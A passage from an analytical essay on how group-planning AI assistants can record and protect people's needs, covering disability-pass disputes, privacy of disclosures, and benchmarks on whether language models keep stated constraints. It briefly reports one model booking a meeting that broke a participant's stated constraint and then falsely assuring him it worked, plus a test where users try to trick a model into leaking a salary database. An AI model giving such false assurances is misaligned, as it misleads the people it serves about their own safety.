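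Disney tightened the rules again in 2024, blaming abuse and the growing number of passes, which had tripled since 2019, according to Disney Tourist Blog's *New DAS Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Disney Parks*. The increase doesn't show that more people were lying. Disney had begun charging other visitors for shorter waits during those years, so both honest and dishonest people had more reason to ask for a free pass.

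Under its new rules, Disney refused a disability pass to Shannon Bonadurer, who can't wait long in the heat because she uses an ileostomy bag (Fortune, 2025). A class action filed in California in February 2025 alleges that Disneyland now reserves the pass for people with developmental disabilities and excludes those with physical ones (MacDonald, *Disneyland discriminates against physically disabled visitors, lawsuit alleges*). Disney World also added a clause to the pass's terms that prevents users from joining class actions (Mickey Visit, *Disney World Adds Language Preventing Class Action Lawsuits to Disability Pass Terms*).

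The dispute was still unresolved in spring 2026. A shareholder's proposal for an independent review of the changes received 5% of the vote on March 18, and the class action was still pending, according to Wheelchair Travel's *News Roundup*. The mediation deadline for a separate complaint to Florida's human relations commission passed the same day, and the complaint then went to investigation, according to WDWNT's *Disney DAS Discrimination Complaint Advances to State Investigation After Mediation Deadline Missed* (2026).

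### What the remedies cost honest people

A group assistant could respond to the risk of false claims in at least five ways.

| Remedy | Effect on Guest 6's false claim | Cost to honest members |
|---|---|---|
| Take people at their word | None | Very little |
| Protect only needs on a fixed list | Stops it, unless he picks something on the list | People with unlisted needs get no protection |
| Ask for documents | Probably stops it | Time, money and privacy |
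| Limit the number of claims | Stops it after a few dinners | People with constant needs run out |
| Ask what would happen otherwise | Stops it, unless he lies about the consequences too | A slightly awkward question |

Uber takes people at their word when they ask it to waive waiting fees. This works best when people would gain little from a false claim or when the others would find out. Guest 6's friends know where he lives and will probably tease him about the Canteen. At a conference of strangers, a false claim is safer for the person who makes it. The organiser can often accommodate it without harm, for example by ordering an unnecessary vegan lunch, but an unnecessary change of venue could affect everybody.

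A fixed list of needs is quick to use and applies equally to everyone. "Step-free access, allergies, prayer times, interpreters" would cover Ana, Ben and many other people, but Bonadurer's case shows what can happen to someone whose condition the list's writers didn't anticipate. A dishonest guest can also learn from the list which needs to claim. The list is more useful as a set of prompts, with a space for anything else, than as a limit on what counts.

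Requiring documents is the most burdensome remedy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told employees with pending accommodation requests to replace medical documents more than six months old. It had about 3,000 requests waiting and expected to take six to eight months to process them, according to Government Executive (2026), so a doctor's letter could expire before the agency made a decision. The Labor Department plans to conduct yearly reviews of accommodations it has already granted, and may ask for new medical documents each time (Heckman (2026), in *Disability accommodations at Labor get extra scrutiny with annual reviews*). For a permanent condition like Ana's, a yearly letter would contain no new information.

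Incomplete paperwork is weak evidence of dishonesty. California's state auditor checked 96 approved applications for parking permits and found that 70 lacked a full description of the disability. But an official who reviewed the same applications told Dorfman that 90% contained enough information to show that the applicant was permanently disabled.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who claim a need are lying, and that requiring documents stops all ten. If it also deters one in five of the honest claimants, 18 people with real needs go without protection. The groups avoid ten disappointing dinners, but up to 18 people can't safely take part in theirs. Requiring documents may still be worthwhile when a claim is very burdensome to meet, such as one that permanently changes a hospital's rota, but hardly ever for a restaurant booking.

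Limiting the number of claims is unfair to people whose needs recur, even though everyone gets the same allowance. If the friends dine together every week and each may claim three needs a year, Ana is guaranteed a restaurant she can get into on only three evenings out of 52. Guest 6, who has no needs, can use all three claims as vetoes. The limit would work better for preferences. Each friend could veto three restaurants a year without giving a reason, so Guest 6 could avoid the Bistro on a tired evening without inventing a need.

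Asking people what would happen if a need weren't met is the most promising of the five, because it applies the definition of a need directly. If the guests are asked what would happen at the Bistro, Ben can confirm it is safe for him and Ana that she can get in, while Guest 6 has to say he would get home half an hour later. Somebody could then offer him a lift. He may still lie, but some people who would call a preference a "need" will hesitate to say they couldn't come at all.

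An assistant should ask about consequences rather than diagnoses. "Could you take part if we went there?" is usually enough, and Bonadurer wouldn't have to describe her bowels to get a seat in the shade. The assistant should also ask everyone the same question, because Dorfman's results suggest that otherwise people whose disability doesn't show will be asked most often.

### Keeping the reason private

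A person who discloses a need to an assistant may not want the rest of the group to know. In American workplaces, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep the medical information they collect in separate, confidential files. They may tell a manager about a necessary restriction or accommodation, and first-aid staff about a condition that might require emergency treatment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law in workplaces, advises employers not to tell colleagues that someone has an accommodation, because this usually reveals a disability. If a colleague asks why somebody gets to work from home, the employer can reply that it doesn't discuss one employee's situation with another.

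A group assistant could reveal Ben's need to different degrees:

1. "Ben is allergic to peanuts" gives the reason and its owner.
2. "We need a kitchen without peanuts" gives the reason only.
3. "The Noodle bar won't work tonight" gives neither.
4. "How about the Bistro?" doesn't even mention that the assistant ruled anything out.

Each step hides more but makes it harder for the others to help. Friends who have seen only the fourth message can't suggest another safe restaurant, and one of them might bring peanut brittle to share. Ben may well prefer the first message for his own safety, so the assistant should ask him which he wants.

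Even the fourth message can identify Ben if the friends can also see the assistant's shortlist. Suppose they know each shortlist contains every open restaurant that suits everyone coming, and that Ben was away last week but is back this week.

| Place | Last week, without Ben | This week, with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Loft | not listed | not listed |
| Noodle bar | listed | not listed |
| Bistro | listed | listed |
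| Canteen | listed | listed |

Guest 3 wonders what happened to the Noodle bar, and can work it out in three steps.

1. The other five came both times, and the Noodle bar suited all of them last week. If nobody's needs have changed, the new requirement is Ben's.
2. The Noodle bar is step-free, and it is cheaper and quieter than the Bistro, which is still on the list. The problem therefore isn't access, price or noise.
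3. The most obvious remaining difference is that the Noodle bar cooks with peanuts.

Guest 3 can't be certain that Ben is avoiding sesame, because Ben might have another reason to stay away, such as an ex-girlfriend who works there. But Guest 3 can now make a good guess about a medical condition that the assistant never mentioned.

The assistant could prevent the comparison by leaving out the Noodle bar every week, whether or not Ben is coming. On the evening he was away, this would have sent the other five to the Bistro, which they gave a total of 31 points, instead of the Noodle bar, which they gave 41, so they would have lost 2 points each to protect a secret they didn't know about.

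It could also hide suitable places at random, so that a missing restaurant means less. Suppose Guest 3 had thought there was a 2% chance that Ben had such an allergy, and the assistant leaves out any suitable place one time in five. The Noodle bar is certain to be missing if Ben is allergic and has a 20% chance of being missing if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is allergic is then

0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 9%

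That leaves Ben plenty of room for denial. But if the Noodle bar is missing on three evenings when he comes, and the assistant made a new random choice each time, the figure rises to about 72%. Random hiding protects a secret much better for one dinner than for a year of dinners, and it means the group misses some good restaurants. For most friends, it would be simpler for the assistant to show one suggestion at a time and hide the full list. All of these methods also assume that the assistant won't reveal a secret when somebody asks it directly, but language models sometimes do.

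Collecting evidence of needs also creates a privacy risk. In July 2026, the Labor Department discovered that somebody with authorised access had emailed a spreadsheet to a personal address, listing nearly 3,150 employees who had requested accommodations since October 2023, according to Government Executive's *Nearly 3,150 Labor employees seeking disability accommodations impacted by data leak* (2026). The spreadsheet gave names, job titles, supervisors and broad categories such as mental health, chronic illness and pregnancy (Government Executive (2026)). It contained no detailed diagnoses, but the category alone could expose an employee who had hidden depression from colleagues. An AI assistant would expose less in a leak if it stored only the constraint, such as "can't eat at places with peanuts", and discarded the doctor's letter.

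### The Labor Department's plan to sort requests with AI

The same department now wants software to help decide which claims get attention first. In August 2026, Government Executive's *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* described an internal email about four AI applications under review. They could:

- sort requests by likely complexity and by whether the documents seem sufficient;
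- flag incomplete or inconsistent medical documents;
- send employees updates and ask them for missing information;
- assess whether the requested change would help with the documented limitation, and suggest alternatives that would work equally well.

Staff would still make the decisions. According to the email, they are slowed down because they must currently engage with every request "regardless of completeness or likely outcome".

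The Labor Department told union representatives in June that it had about 1,000 disability accommodation requests pending, according to Purifoy, in *Punching In*. One employee had sent documents from two healthcare providers in March 2025 and was still waiting in August 2026. Another got permission to work partly from home after six months, but not the chair and desk he had asked for. Employees blamed the delays on a staff shortage and a surge in requests after the order to return to the office. Members of Congress have complained that the department seldom considers temporary accommodations while people wait (Heckman, 2026, *Labor’s disability accommodation delays under scrutiny by House lawmakers*).

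Jodi Hershey, who used to handle accommodation requests for a federal agency, told Government Executive that the current system was failing disabled employees and that AI could help them through the process. But she doubted that a human decision at the end would be much of a safeguard. If software has already sorted the case, flagged the documents and proposed an answer, she said, "the human is grading the algorithm's homework". She wanted officials to be able to reach a different conclusion from the software's, and employees to know that a machine was involved. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, warned that running confidential medical records through AI tools could create privacy problems.

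Hershey worried most about the order of the queue, since the people with the least documentation often have the least access to good healthcare. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 pending requests are well documented, that staff can decide 100 a month, and that 100 new ones arrive each month in the same proportions. If staff take requests in order of arrival, everybody waits about ten months. If they always take the well-documented ones first, that backlog shrinks by only 30 a month, because 70 more keep arriving. Staff would need almost two years to clear it, and until then they wouldn't open any poorly documented requests. The 300 people who had already submitted such requests would get no decision in that time, even though nobody had refused them and a human had signed every decision made.

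The department could avoid this by capping how long any request can wait, or by using the software mainly to help people complete their paperwork. It could also grant cheap requests, such as the chair, provisionally and check them afterwards. A group assistant can grant requests provisionally more easily than a government department can. If it doubts Guest 6's story, it can still treat his need as real for tonight, book the Canteen, and ask him privately before the next dinner what would have happened at the Bistro.

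## Whether language models keep the needs they are told

Hard constraints, penalties, lexical orders and rights all depend on a correct record of who needs what. In a group chat, that record begins as an ordinary sentence. Ben types "I can't eat anywhere that cooks with peanuts", and a language model has to turn his message into something that affects the booking. His need can drop out at seven points:

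1. Ben may not mention it, and the assistant may not ask.
2. The model may treat it as a preference.
3. The model may attach it to somebody else.
4. The assistant may have lost it by the time the group picks a restaurant.
5. The condition that the assistant stores may differ slightly from what Ben meant.
6. The facts about the restaurant may be wrong or missing.
7. The group may change the plan, and nobody may check again.

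If an assistant handled each of the seven steps correctly 95% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would keep Ben's need through all seven only about 70% of the time. Researchers have tested some of these steps on recent models, some only on models from 2024, and others hardly at all.

### Needs that nobody mentions

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant's memory of past conversations can lead to unsafe advice. In one example, which resembles Ben's dinner, the user is cooking for a few coworkers, none of whom mentioned a food restriction when invited. The assistant approves the usual menu, reasoning that colleagues normally speak up about their dietary needs. But some people keep quiet, as Dorfman's respondents did about their disabilities, so silence is poor evidence that everyone can eat everything. We don't know how often assistants make this mistake in real groups.

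The closest measurements come from simulations. In GroupTravelBench, the benchmark for group trips, the best model recorded only 64% of the travellers' wishes. Yang and colleagues had models schedule meetings for simulated coworkers, who either gave their full availability at the start or held some of it back until the model asked. GLM-5.3, the best of 26 models at this task, found a valid time for 85% of the meetings when the coworkers gave their full availability at the start, and for 75% when it had to ask.

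Even people trying to list every requirement leave some out. Lee and colleagues asked six professionals to plan tasks from their own jobs with U-Define, the tool that lets users mark rules as hard or soft. All six struggled to collect and enter their rules, partly because they had followed many of them for so long that they no longer thought about them. Ana may say "step-free" and forget to mention that she needs a wide toilet door, because every restaurant she usually goes to has one. An assistant could ask her about the door, but it shouldn't assume the answer.

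### One allergy against three people's wishes

*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model treats a need like Ben's allergy as more than a preference once the user has mentioned it. In short conversations with ten models, the user mentioned a serious personal fact, such as a severe allergy, a physical limitation, a phobia or a trauma, along with three unimportant ones. After three trivia questions, the user asked eagerly about an activity that would be harmless for most people but dangerous or distressing for that user. In some versions, the user also said that one, two or three companions would love to do it.

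A reply passed if it acknowledged the serious fact and took proper account of it. It didn't have to advise against the activity.

| Companions who want the activity | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three | 43% |

The models did worse when the companions wanted something that would harm the user, and worse still as more of them wanted it. Scores fell much less when three companions had unrelated wishes, so the extra people weren't the main problem. The average rating has the same fault, since each extra guest who likes the Loft makes Ana's 0 count for less, but no developer had told these models to add up preferences. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, passed almost every test when the user was alone and 78% with three companions who wanted the harmful option. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74% to 32%.

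With two companions, adding "Be helpful and harmless" to the request raised the average for six of the models only from 48% to 52%. *SafeCRS* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that developers usually train models to block what is harmful regardless of who the user is, whereas whether a meal or a film is suitable can depend on one user's religion, age or past trauma. Peanut sauce is harmless to most people, so a general instruction to avoid harm may not lead a model to rule it out for Ben.

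A specific reminder worked far better. When the user asked the model to consider "my personal risks, sensitivities and constraints", the average rose to 95%. The models could evidently recognise most of these needs but often failed to account for them without a reminder. A developer can build one into every request, and newer models would probably do better than these even without it. Still, if Ben ate with the group every week, a 5% failure rate would mean two or three failures a year.

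### Whose need it is, and where the assistant keeps it

A parent or organiser often states somebody else's need. Alberts and colleagues tested this case by giving a companion the serious condition and the user a strong wish. Llama 3.1 405B dropped from 85% to 65%, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1% to 42%, and Llama 3 70B stayed at about 73%. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that protects the user will protect other people equally well.

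In a long-running group chat, the assistant also has to remember who said what. Many assistants use a memory system, which stores notes on past messages and looks them up later. Most are designed for a single user, so when two statements conflict, the newer one replaces the older. That makes sense if Ben first says he avoids peanuts and later says his doctor has cleared him to eat them, but it is dangerous if Guest 4 writes "I can eat anything" and the system treats this as an update to Ben's restriction.

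*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in group chats using long, generated workplace conversations in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. It asks questions on behalf of particular members, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best memory system answered 46% of the questions correctly. A simple keyword search of the original messages answered 43% correctly, which was better than four of the five purpose-built memory systems.

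Two kinds of question were especially hard:

- When the group had changed an earlier decision, no system got more than 27% right, and one got 5%.
- When people used the same word differently, or different words for the same thing, the best system got 38%. Among the six friends, Ana might say "accessible" and mean step-free, while Guest 4 means close to a station.

These scores would be higher on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had failed to answer. The memory systems also used an older model to write their notes, and the chats were about projects and deadlines, so the scores are not a failure rate for allergies. The pattern of errors is still useful. On 41% to 79% of the questions, depending on the system and the industry, the system never found the message that contained the answer. Much less often, it found the message but answered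 wrongly.

A group assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by storing needs separately from the rest of the chat. Six people's needs fit on a short list that records each person's name and original words, and the assistant can read the whole list before making each plan. Only the person concerned should be able to change an entry.

The model must also recognize when a stored need applies. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests this with requests that don't mention the need directly. For example, a user who has told the assistant about a tree nut allergy later asks about macarons. Macarons normally contain almond flour, so the assistant should warn the user. Keyword search would be little help here, since the two messages share no keywords.

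### Rank in place of need

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, around their formula of weights and a set F of permitted actions. One test gives the assistant conflicting instructions from users of different ranks, and another covers meetings. In a third, the assistant guards restricted information, such as a salary database, while some users try to trick it.

The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models.

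| Model | Chooses the right instructions | Carries them out | Keeps information from unauthorised users | Gives it to authorised users | Finds a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89 | 92 | 98 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 | 93 | 99 | 74 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76 | 92 | 98 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 89 | 99.9 | 60 | 69 |
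| Llama 3 70B | 54 | 35 | 91 | 87 | 23 |

The meeting test is the one most like planning a dinner. Even the best model failed it one time in five, and success rates fell as the groups grew from 2 people to 20. In one failure, a participant called Rupert said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00, because he had to maintain a critical system. Llama 3 70B acknowledged this constraint, but then booked 10:30, announced a consensus and assured him that the time worked for him too.

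Yang and colleagues then ran a version in which only a single organiser spoke, using the same participants' calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for the four models tested this way. Keeping track of several people's statements was therefore a large part of the difficulty. The exact rates are less certain because they also depended on which model played the participants.

The information test is relevant to Ben's privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked anything, but about 40% of the time it failed to give authorised users information they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more, and its score for protecting information fell from nearly 100 in the first round to 91 by the tenth. A group planning a holiday could easily go through ten rounds in an evening.

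None of the three tests gives needs special protection. Suppose an intern who uses a wheelchair asks for a step-free venue, and the chief executive asks for the roof terrace, which has stairs. A model would score well under Muses-Bench's rules for refusing the intern's request. Yang and colleagues warn that the seniority ranking is a setting for their test, not a recommendation, and that relying on seniority alone could reinforce power inequalities. They think users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

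A developer could adapt the formula by putting each person's needs into F, whatever their rank. The scores above would then help indicate how well models follow an explicit policy, but none of them measures whether a model would defend the intern's need against the chief executive.

### From a sentence to a condition

A computer can check a need reliably only if somebody states it precisely. Once a U-Define user has entered the rules, four steps follow:

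1. A language model translates each hard rule into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or before something else.
2. The tool translates the result back into plain language, and the user confirms it or deletes the rule and tries again.
3. Another model writes three plans and converts them into a form that a model checker can read.
4. The checker lists the hard rules that each plan breaks. A separate language model rates how well the plan follows the soft rules, from one to five stars, and explains its rating.

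U-Define shows all three plans, including any that break hard rules, and puts those with the fewest violations at the top. It then uses the violations to guide the next attempt. So if the planner proposed only the Loft and the Noodle bar, the user would see both, each with one broken rule.

Lee and colleagues tested the tool on 12 everyday users, who each planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Every user tried four versions, and the table compares three of them with the full tool.

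| Version | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds of fixing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules only | Lower | Lower | Fewer |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | No significant difference | More |
| Neither | Lower | Lower | More |

With only 12 users, the study could easily have missed a real advantage over soft rules alone. Hard rules alone probably got lower ratings because they were rigid and because each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting. Users were much less forgiving when the tool missed a violation of a hard rule than when it missed a violation of a soft one, and one user called missing a hard one "a deal breaker". Lee and colleagues advise developers to use hard rules sparingly, which is a good reason to reserve them for needs.

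Some users also noticed that the AI judge could give five stars to a plan that broke hard rules. The judge was rating only the soft rules, so this wasn't strictly an error. The Loft's 44 points have the same problem, because a high score for what people like doesn't show whether Ana can get in.

The six professionals, who included an interior designer and a construction superintendent, relied much more on hard rules. Many of their rules didn't fit the tool's logic, which deals with the order and timing of events. It can express "Paint the walls before installing the toilet" but not a budget limit of $3,500, which needs arithmetic. Ana's need for a door wider than 70 centimetres would cause the same problem, although ordinary code could easily check it.

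Lee and colleagues also compared the translations of 36 hard rules with versions written by people, and found an average similarity of 83%. This figure measures how closely the text matches character by character, so it doesn't show how many rules kept their meaning. Many of the differences were harmless variations in wording, but four translations left out a logical connection. For example, a rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became a rule that the cook must get one at some point.

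A one-character error in a rule can change which options it allows. Suppose the correct rule for the dinner is "step_free & peanut_free", where "&" means "and", but the model writes "|", which means "or". The two versions differ in one character out of 23, so they are 96% similar, yet the incorrect rule allows the Loft and the Noodle bar, which the correct rule excludes. Translating the rule back into plain language should reveal the mistake if Ana or Ben reads the translation carefully.

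### What confused people about numbers

U-Define's two labels replaced the sliders in the same team's earlier tool, *VeriPlan* (2025), which let users set the strictness of each rule as a percentage. At 100%, a plan that broke the rule was invalid. At lower settings, the model checker was less likely to test the rule at all.

Four of the 12 people who tried the tool were unsure what the percentages did, and one said choosing them felt "a bit up in the air". But users rated the tool significantly more useful than a version without sliders, and seven found the sliders particularly helpful for tasks such as scheduling, where priorities change.

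One participant, planning how to move patients around a hospital, set two safety rules to 100% and a third to 70% as a way of negotiating. A setting of 70% might suit a preference, such as a quiet table. But if Ana set "step-free" to 70% to seem flexible, the checker would sometimes not check for stairs, and she couldn't tell when.

### Asking a model or checking its work

A developer with a clear condition can put it in the model's instructions or have a separate program enforce it. Instructions can work well, as the reminder in *CURATe* did, but their effect varies. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of every user's authority and an explicit procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

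They also tried removing the overruled requests before the model saw them, much as a filter removes the Loft before anyone adds up the ratings. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 50% to 65%. It didn't help Qwen3-30B, possibly because the deleted requests contained useful context.

Adding a planner that searches by explicit rules can also help. *ChinaTravel* (2024) reports that an agent combining such a planner with a language model was better than the comparison methods at handling several travel preferences at once, although some conflicting preferences remained difficult.

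In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), language models play the members of a tour group, propose one-day itineraries and vote on them. The software checks each proposal against limits such as a budget of $100 a person and a finishing time of 18:00. With the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, 14% of the proposals broke a limit, while none did with Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-5.4-mini.

These limits covered only time and money, and everything else about the members went to a vote. Kikuta used Qwen3.5-9B again for 50 meetings in which at least one of the three members had to compromise. An AI judge estimated each member's satisfaction and gave 11.3% of them 4 or less out of 10. When the members' preferences matched, the figure was 0.7%. In one meeting, the others kept rejecting proposals from a member called Elena until she gave in to end the discussion. The judge rated her satisfaction at 3. The software would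 have accepted the itinerary even if she had been trying to avoid stairs, because the limits didn't cover stairs.

For a dinner, it is sensible to have the language model read the chat and draft the condition "no peanuts in the kitchen", have Ben confirm it, and have a few lines of ordinary code remove every restaurant that fails it. Any remaining errors are then in the condition or in the facts about the restaurants.

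### Facts about the place

Maps are a common source of wrong information. *OmniPath* (2026) describes "accessibility traps", routes that look valid on a digital map but a wheelchair user can't follow. City maps mainly record which paths connect, and may leave out steep sideways slopes or gaps that can trap a wheel.

Language models add their own errors. *VLAN* (2026) tests models that use images and text to give directions to different kinds of users. For wheelchair users, the models were better at producing plausible directions than at respecting the exact limits on width, clearance and surface. Someone reading the directions might not notice the errors.

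*OPENPATH* (2026) describes a trip planner for New York that treats wheelchair access as a binding constraint while it builds the route, so it drops an impassable stretch before planning the rest of the journey. The planner also lists the entrances, ramps and stations with lifts on each route, so a traveller can check them or report a mistake. A restaurant assistant could likewise tell Ana, "Level entrance on the left side, toilet door 80 centimetres, confirmed by phone on Tuesday," so that she could spot an error before leaving home.

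All three projects deal with streets and stations. No comparable project seems to have measured how often assistants are wrong about a restaurant's steps, toilet doors or frying oil, although this may be the most important failure rate for Ana and Ben.

### When the plan changes

Groups rarely keep their first plan. On Friday afternoon, Guest 5 might ask whether they could sit outside, "if possible", and the assistant would have to look for a new restaurant that still meets the needs it used to choose the first one.

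*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested a similar situation with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models. The user gave a fixed budget for a trip and then added an optional wish, such as eating a certain cuisine several times "if possible". The budget was too low for any plan to satisfy the wish and everything else, so the model should have kept to the budget and given up the wish. GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases, and Llama in 62%.

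Oh and colleagues built on *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark that counts a budget as a user need and a hard constraint. A budget matters less to most travellers than a severe allergy, and a model may be less likely to ignore an allergy than a budget. They didn't test that, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the error is worrying for a group assistant because the models gave priority to a request that users had said was optional.

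The order of the messages also mattered. In a *Flex-TravelPlanner* test where every request could be met, GPT-4o kept to the budget 63% of the time when the user mentioned it last, and 47% when another requirement came after it. In *CURATe*, by contrast, models did better when the serious fact came at the start of the conversation than in the middle. The tasks may explain the difference, since the later messages in *CURATe* were mostly trivia questions, whereas those in *Flex-TravelPlanner* made the model rewrite its plan. In either case, an assistant should keep Ben safe regardless of when he mentions his need.

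The assistant can prevent this by rerunning every stored check whenever the restaurant, the menu, the date or the guest list changes. When Guest 5 asks for an outdoor table, it should search only places that pass Ana's and Ben's checks, and tell him if none has a terrace. It should also recheck the Bistro when the menu changes, even if the booking stays the same, because the new dessert may contain peanuts.
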